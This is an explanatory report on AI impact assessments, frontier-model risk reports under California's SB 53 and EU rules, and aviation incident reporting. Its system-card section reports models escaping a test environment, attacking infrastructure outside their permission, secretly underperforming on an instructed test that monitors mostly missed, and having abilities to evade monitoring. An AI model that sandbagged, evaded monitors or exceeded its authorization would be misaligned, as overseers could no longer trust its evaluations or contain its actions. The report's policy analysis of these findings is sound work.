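A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the 1,600 applicants, and half of all applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Lighthouse Reports found a substantial gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so chance is less likely to explain that one.

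The city did not need to settle this, because it had required the pilot to show that the model treated applicants without bias and detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

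Smart Check passed the paper assessments, but the pilot and its two tests stopped it. According to the register entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted this on both points. When the city last edited the entry, in September 2025, it was marked "out of use" but still contained both claims.

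Even the stopping rule was incomplete, since neither Lighthouse Reports nor MIT Technology Review mentions a numerical limit for bias or accuracy. A limit fixed in advance would have made the result depend less on one politician's judgement. The pilot also exposed real applicants to a faulty model, which may be hard to avoid entirely. Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. A city can limit the damage by running the model silently at first, comparing its flags with the caseworkers' and investigating only the people the caseworkers chose.

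### The objection to the purpose

The Participation Council had two objections to the model. Its members feared that it would discriminate, and the pilot's results supported them. They also thought that the city should not score welfare applicants at all, an objection that even a perfect pilot result would not have answered.

A system can do harm by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma." Accurate facial recognition, for instance, can still deter people from joining a protest. A technical audit finds harm from failures much more easily than harm from a system that works as specified.

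The council's proportionality argument was not decisive either. Its 3% figure counted fraud, while Smart Check looked for any error serious enough to investigate, including honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt. The city was also screening every applicant before Smart Check existed. When it dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called that "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

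The underlying disagreement was about how a city should treat people who ask for help, and no measurement of the model could settle it. The city heard the council's objection in March 2022, before its first bias test. But it left the question to the project team, and the elected council learned of the project only when the pilot was about to start. An assessment can't resolve a dispute like this, but its entry on the model's purpose can record the objection, the response to it, and the name of an elected official who accepts responsibility for going ahead.

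### Testing the form itself

If the choice of questions matters this much, a better form might produce better assessments, though there is little evidence on this. By 2021, researchers and organisations had introduced 38 methods of AI impact assessment, but few had published evaluations of their templates. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) designed a template and ran a user study.

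The researchers, from Nokia Bell Labs, drafted the template from the EU AI Act, a US risk management framework and ISO 42001, a standard that requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI systems. They revised it over five rounds of individual sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They then filled it in for a real app that helps people in meetings, and showed the result to 8 practitioners from the same company and 5 compliance experts. This group found it more complete and broader than a report with the typical structure of existing assessments, and rated the two about equally adaptable to different uses and roles.

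That is useful evidence that professionals find the template clear and thorough. The study did not test whether an assessment written with it predicts harm correctly or changes a decision to launch. The participants build AI or check its compliance, and none represented the people a system judges. A meeting app is also easier to assess than a welfare system. Amsterdam's assessments might well have scored highly in a similar study, since professionals had approved them and the objections came from welfare recipients.

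### Who must carry out an assessment

Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks for life and health insurance. According to Recital 96, public services include education, healthcare, social services and housing. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment, even though the Act treats that use as high-risk.

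Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the postponement of this duty to 2 December 2027. A city that launched a model like Smart Check after that date would probably have to comply. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not have to wait for permission. It would also have to update the assessment when any of the six elements changed.

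Amsterdam could probably have completed all six elements in early 2023 with the documents it already had, and then launched the model. Article 27 doesn't require a comparison with alternatives, a consultation, a pilot or a condition for stopping. Nor does it specifically require a bias test. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to check for bias when this is strictly necessary, but creates no obligation to check.

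Many of these deployers will already have to complete a data protection impact assessment. According to the law firm Freshfields, that assessment focuses on risks to personal data, while the Article 27 assessment also covers rights such as freedom of expression and access to justice. The same 2026 amendment lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it, but the deployer still has to cover whatever the earlier document left out. The EU's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire, which was still being prepared when the Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

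Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments, review their systems every year and publish summaries. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a law on 14 May 2026 that repealed and replaced it. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law eliminates the duties to carry out impact assessments and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

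The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), deployers will have to make specified disclosures, explain decisions, correct errors, let people request a human review and keep records for three years. Under rules like these, an applicant wrongly flagged by a model like Amsterdam's might learn what had happened and contest it, but the deployer would not have to estimate beforehand how many people the model would wrongly flag.

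## Risk reports published before a frontier model is released

Amsterdam knew that Smart Check would score welfare applicants, so it could work out whom the model might harm. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because people will use the model to write essays, diagnose patients, break into computers and do many things nobody at the company thought of. Companies that train the largest models therefore assess the worst a model could do and argue that their safeguards are good enough. They usually publish the results at release in a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

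This method is meant to assess catastrophic risks. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't show whether the model treats welfare applicants fairly, so a city that wants to use the model for welfare applications still has to do its own assessment.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focus on a specific harm, a novice using the model's help to make a known pathogen. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model that could give such help as "High". The company thinks a novice's main obstacles include a lack of laboratory skill, so it tested how well Astra could solve laboratory problems and compared its scores with a baseline drawn from human experts.

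| Test | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. On the third test, Astra refused to fully answer about 16 of the 60 questions, and it would have scored below the threshold without credit for them. With that credit, it passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution.

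OpenAI then had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. It expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so refusals, blocked answers and account bans should stop most attempts even if one dangerous answer gets through.

The next rating, "Critical", covers help for an expert who wants to create a new pathogen. Astra stayed below OpenAI's limit on all four tests for this. In one, it predicted how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a limit of 0.75. OpenAI set that limit after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change its methods and limits as it learns more.

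Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, call for developers to fix such limits before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A limit the developer can change offers less protection, but a permanent one would also be a mistake because the tests become outdated so quickly. OpenAI is already considering retiring two of the four tests in the table because they may have become too easy for its models.

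### What California's SB 53 requires

Developers published these reports voluntarily until California made them a legal duty. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to two groups of companies:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
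- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

The duties to assess risk fall almost entirely on large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

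SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as a model wrongly denying benefits to a million people.

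A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company is using it internally. The developer chooses most of the content but must then comply with it. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

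The developer must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to comply. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

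The third duty concerns models that only the company's own staff use. Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

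*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Frontier companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The checking is less developed than the rest of this approach. The law doesn't require an independent audit, and Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

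### The EU's Model Report

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI. The code's safety chapter requires a *Model Report* for each model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a provider has used more than 10^25 operations to train the model, a tenth of California's threshold.

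| | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reads it | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if one is necessary |
| Risks covered | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Test evidence | Summaries of assessments and results | Full results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
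| Outside evaluators | State how far they were involved | Use them, with some exceptions, and provide their reports |
| Case for release | Not required | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make it unacceptable |

The case for release is the most useful addition in the EU's Model Report. A company can meet SB 53's requirements by listing test results and safeguards without connecting them. In the EU, providers have to connect them and name the conditions under which the argument would fail, which also gives them a list of what to watch for after release. The Model Report's main drawback is that outsiders see much less of it than of an SB 53 report, so the AI Office may be the only body able to notice a bad argument.

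### Checking the Astra card

SB 53 asks large developers for four summaries, and most of what it requires is in the Astra card.

| Required summary | What the card contains |
| --- | --- |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Detailed tests on weapons and cyberattacks; tests related to loss of control |
| Results | "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, below "High" for AI self-improvement; no rating for loss of control |
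| Outside evaluators | SecureBio on biology, Irregular on cybersecurity, Gray Swan on hidden malicious instructions, the UK AI Security Institute on monitoring |
| Other steps under the framework | New safeguards and monitoring, but no risk tiers |

The strongest evidence concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, without hints. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results alone might have justified a lower rating, but OpenAI used its own, more worrying results and chose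 "Critical", the highest level. In an update before the release, OpenAI said it would initially limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a group of testers.

The evidence on loss of control is harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. It then built a test in which a model works on extremely hard hacking problems and could instead attack an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which it has no permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of such evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account for the public, describes Astra's improved alignment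 without that warning.

A capability test also depends on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide what it was doing. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that was secretly underperforming. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore less reassuring for Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the result is no evidence that Astra hid abilities in other tests, because it was following instructions in this one.

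The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. OpenAI reported this limitation in the card and released the model anyway. Neither SB 53 nor the institute could have forced OpenAI to wait for the remaining tests.

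OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch after its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. Both relied on an internal safeguards report, which the public card only summarizes. OpenAI also withheld the names of the software Astra broke into because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers can't check how well protected those targets were.

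### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

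OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. The four risks are the ones listed in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both the EU and California rules in mind. It may also have given the tiers to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, but that would not satisfy a California duty to publish them.

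OpenAI's reply works better for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for loss of control. The Astra card assesses the first two at length, so a missing tier there might be mostly a matter of labels. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so no rating could replace the missing tier. The card contains many relevant test results, but readers can't tell how serious OpenAI thinks the risk is or which of its promised safeguards should apply.

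The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost no more than $3 million, or 0.6% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can't bring the case itself. Still, the allegation shows that publication can work, because an outside group compared OpenAI's promises with its system cards and found a discrepancy. It also shows companies that they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. Ziosi and her co-authors list the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

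Less than three weeks before Forlini's story, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### The voluntary federal arrangements

The federal government had no comparable law in 2026 and relied on agreements with the companies. In June the White House issued an order under which developers can choose to let the government examine a model before they release it. Officials finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which tests the government wanted or what would count as a bad result.

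On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. It has gone by two names. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four points:

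- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

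On paper, the accord is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. It calls for an outside audit, while SB 53 only requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors. It also covers training, long before release. But it creates no legal duty. As Mascellino reports them, none of its four points requires a company to publish its findings or send them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

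*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start.

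California law could give the accord some legal force. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates the industry's agreed best practices, which the signatories plan to meet regularly to develop. If a company included the outside audit in its framework, the law would require it to have one done.

### Whether release is too late

Models can do harm before they are released, while developers use them internally. The July 2026 breaches happened during testing. SB 53's transparency report would have come too late to prevent them, because it is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count.

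The Astra card also reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the July breaches. When OpenAI then realised that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it strengthened its safeguards again and paused any work with Astra that didn't comply until staff could fix the problem. Some of that work had therefore been running without the safeguards OpenAI came to consider necessary, at least a little while before the public could read anything about the model's risks.

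SB 53's confidential summaries address this problem only partly. If a company begins using a new model the day after it sends a summary, the state may hear nothing about the model's risks for three months. A company might also never release its most dangerous model. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a launch, but SB 53 requires no public report on a model that stays inside the company, even if staff keep using it.

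One objection to earlier assessment is that it takes a lot of work. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and brought in several outside groups, one of which ran out of time. Developers also produce many intermediate versions of a model, most of which the public will never use, and fully assessing each one would take experts away from the versions that matter. A company also cannot finish testing a model before anyone uses it, because testing requires using it. But it can first make sure that the test environment will contain the model.

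Developers also have reasons to keep early assessments confidential. A public report on an unfinished model could reveal a company's plans to its competitors and unpatched flaws to attackers. These are strong reasons not to publish, but weaker reasons not to tell a regulator. California already keeps secret the internal-use summaries it receives every three months. It could instead ask for them before a company gives a new model to most of its staff.

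The cost objection is also weaker if developers assess a model more thoroughly as its use expands. The EU's code calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development and fuller ones later. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass certain alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available inside the company as coding agents. SB 53 comes close to requiring something similar, because a developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. But the law lets the developer decide what counts as extensive use.

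## Aviation: confidential reports, independent investigation and the 737 MAX

Aviation learns from its failures through three channels. Independent investigators examine accidents and the most dangerous near misses, staff must by law report a long list of lesser events, and people can confidentially report anything else that worries them, including their own mistakes. Advocates of incident reporting for AI often cite this system as a model. All three channels existed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The same flight-control software pushed both aircraft towards the ground.

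| | Investigation under international rules | Mandatory reports in the EU | Voluntary reports to NASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An accident or serious incident | An event on a published list | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe |
| Who acts first | The country where it happened | Pilots, engineers, controllers and other staff | Anyone involved in aviation |
| Receiver | An independent investigation authority | The employer, then a public authority | NASA, which does not regulate airlines |
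| Time limit | Final report within 12 months if possible | 72 hours for staff, then 72 for the employer | None, but 10 days to qualify for a waiver of penalties |
| What the public sees | The full report | A yearly summary | Reports with identities removed |

European investigators can search the mandatory reports to decide which incidents to investigate, and their findings go into the same databases as the reports.

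### Investigations that may not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation. Courts and regulators may assign blame and liability, but only in separate proceedings.

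The country where an accident happens must investigate it, or delegate the investigation to another country or a regional body. Its investigation authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes. The country must also investigate any serious incident involving an aircraft of more than 2,250 kg. Annex 13 defines a "serious incident" as an event that very probably could have ended in an accident, and ICAO notes that the two differ "only in the result". The EU AI Act instead uses "serious incident" for events that did cause harm.

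The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative to the investigation, who can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. Boeing's engineers therefore help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft. They know the design best but have the most to lose, so the rules put them under the lead investigator's control and forbid them to reveal findings without permission.

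Annex 13 protects evidence that people would stop giving if it could easily be used against them. This includes cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical details and the investigators' draft report. A country may release these records for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones. Investigators may quote relevant parts in the final report, but may not publish cockpit audio or the names of the people involved.

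Before publishing, the investigators send the draft to the other countries, which normally have 30 days to comment. The investigators must either amend the report to reflect those comments or, if the commenting country wishes, attach them. If the report takes longer than 12 months, they must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Investigators can recommend changes at any stage, but they cannot order them. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to describe what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will do nothing. AIN's *EASA* (2026) reports that the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) received 39 recommendations in 2025. Under this arrangement, investigators are free to criticise everyone, including the regulator, but their influence depends on others' willingness to act.

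Independence also depends on the country in charge. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that some countries had ended investigations or handed them to other organisations, sometimes without any report. It was mainly concerned about crashes that may have involved deliberate interference, because a government can have reasons not to want the cause found. New guidance, which applies from November 2028, suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the inquiry or invite observers. Neither step is mandatory, so a government determined to control an investigation probably still can.

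### Seventy-two hours to report

Accidents are too rare to reveal most dangers, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires people to report much less serious events. It covers any safety-related event that endangers somebody, or could do so "if not corrected or addressed".

The duty falls on individuals as well as companies. Pilots must report, and so must the people who design, build, maintain and certify aircraft, direct air traffic, run airport safety or load and refuel aircraft. They don't have to judge from scratch what counts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the events, which include:

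- any rejected take-off;
- a bird strike;
- activation of the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall;
- a faulty instrument that misleads the crew;
- flight controls that jam or behave abnormally;
- crew fatigue that could affect safety;
- a design defect that "may result in an unsafe condition".

Most of these events hurt nobody. Several are also easy to identify, since a crew knows, for example, whether it rejected a take-off. Reporting a design defect requires more judgment, because the manufacturer must first decide whether the defect might be unsafe.

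Staff have 72 hours from learning of an event to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority, or EASA if EASA certified the employer. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results and any planned action within 30 days of the original report, and in principle the final results within three months. The authority can demand further action if the employer's response is inadequate. Many reporting laws require only an initial notice, but this one also requires an investigation into what went wrong.

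The regulation protects staff under a principle it calls "just culture". An employer may not penalise staff for honest mistakes that come to light through a report, and authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. National databases must not contain names. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. It also doesn't override national criminal law or stop an injured passenger from suing, although countries may extend it to criminal and civil cases.

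The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that 11 member states had failed to designate a body to enforce these protections. Few countries had made proper arrangements between safety authorities and prosecutors. In small companies, colleagues could still use the events described in a report to work out who had filed it. Although the rule is clear, pilots had some reason to doubt that it would protect them if they admitted an error.

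### TWA 514 and the system at NASA

The American voluntary reporting system began after a warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in bad weather. When cleared for the approach, they thought they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, although they still had higher ground to cross. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, was divided in its 1975 report over how much responsibility lay with the crew and how much with air traffic control.

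Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, which had recently set up an internal reporting programme. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

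A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other witness describes the event and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date. Analysts, mostly retired pilots and controllers, read it and look for urgent hazards.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to the FAA, an airport, a manufacturer or whoever else can fix it. NASA cannot require them to do anything.
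5. NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes names and other revealing details from the rest.
6. Analysts code the report and add it to a public database.

The telephone call in step 3 is possible because the system is confidential and not anonymous.

Under Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation to NASA within ten days of committing or discovering it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person is unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may still record a violation that it discovers independently, even when it waives the penalty.

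This narrow exchange rewards a pilot for disclosing a wrong altitude but does not protect one who flew drunk. The FAA can still use what it learns from other sources, so the public gives up little enforcement to get the information.

### What a hundred thousand reports can show

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them forwarded from airlines' own programmes. The reports can reveal a hazard and how it looked from the cockpit, including why a sensible person made the mistake. They cannot show how often such events happen, because people choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. NASA's guidance treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred.

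Mandatory reports have a similar problem, because staff can overlook or ignore the duty to report. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, attributes the rise in reported incidents since 2019 mainly to better reporting habits, more commercial flights and the spread of GPS interference near conflicts. Only the GPS interference clearly means that flying has become more hazardous. EASA monitors the number of reports partly as a sign of changes in safety culture, so a regulator may worry more about an airline that files fewer reports than its competitors.

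NASA's database received several reports about the 737 MAX after the first crash. *The Dallas Morning News* found them in March 2019, two days after the second crash. One captain complained that the flight manual was inadequate. Two other crews described the nose dropping soon after they engaged the autopilot. These events resembled the crashes but probably had another cause, because the software responsible for the crashes worked only with the autopilot off. The complaint about the manual was the better warning. The FAA could not have determined from either kind of report how likely another crash was.

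### The system Boeing assessed and the system it built

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift, so pilots could raise it further with less force than certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail.

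In the first design, MCAS acted only when the aircraft was pulling hard in a manoeuvre and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It could then move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, Boeing dropped the manoeuvre condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly during an ordinary climb.

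Safety assessors rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be:

| Rating | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight "major". According to the NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing's pilots tested this in a simulator by having the stabiliser move on its own, without simulating the faulty sensor that would make it move. That sensor failure would also set off the stick shaker and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The crew would face several alarms at once, most of them indicating a different problem.

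The "major" rating depended on pilots recognising the movement and countering it within about four seconds. They were then supposed to cut electric power to the stabiliser, using a procedure that 737 pilots already learned for other faults. A US House of Representatives committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that, years before the aircraft entered service, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

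The FAA might have questioned the rating if the relevant staff had known what had changed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the new version of MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The training officials had agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

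Boeing had a strong reason to keep the training short. According to the House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. A finding that pilots needed to practise for an MCAS failure would therefore have been expensive for Boeing, though this doesn't prove that anyone chose the "major" rating to save money.

The assessment failed in two ways. It rested on an untested assumption about people, and part of the FAA was still relying on a description of a weaker system. Canada's rule that departments must review an assessment whenever a system's function changes addresses the second failure, but only if the people who approve the assessment hear about the change.

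### The flight before Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigation authority, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the night before, on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The stick shaker ran, the captain's instruments gave wrong readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, eventually cut power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand.

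After landing, the captain recorded the instrument faults in the maintenance log. He did not mention the stick shaker or that the crew had needed to cut power to the stabiliser. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed and cleared the aircraft to fly. The next crew did not know that cutting the power had saved the previous flight. The KNKT concluded that the earlier flight was a serious incident that called for an investigation, and listed the incomplete log among nine factors that contributed to the crash.

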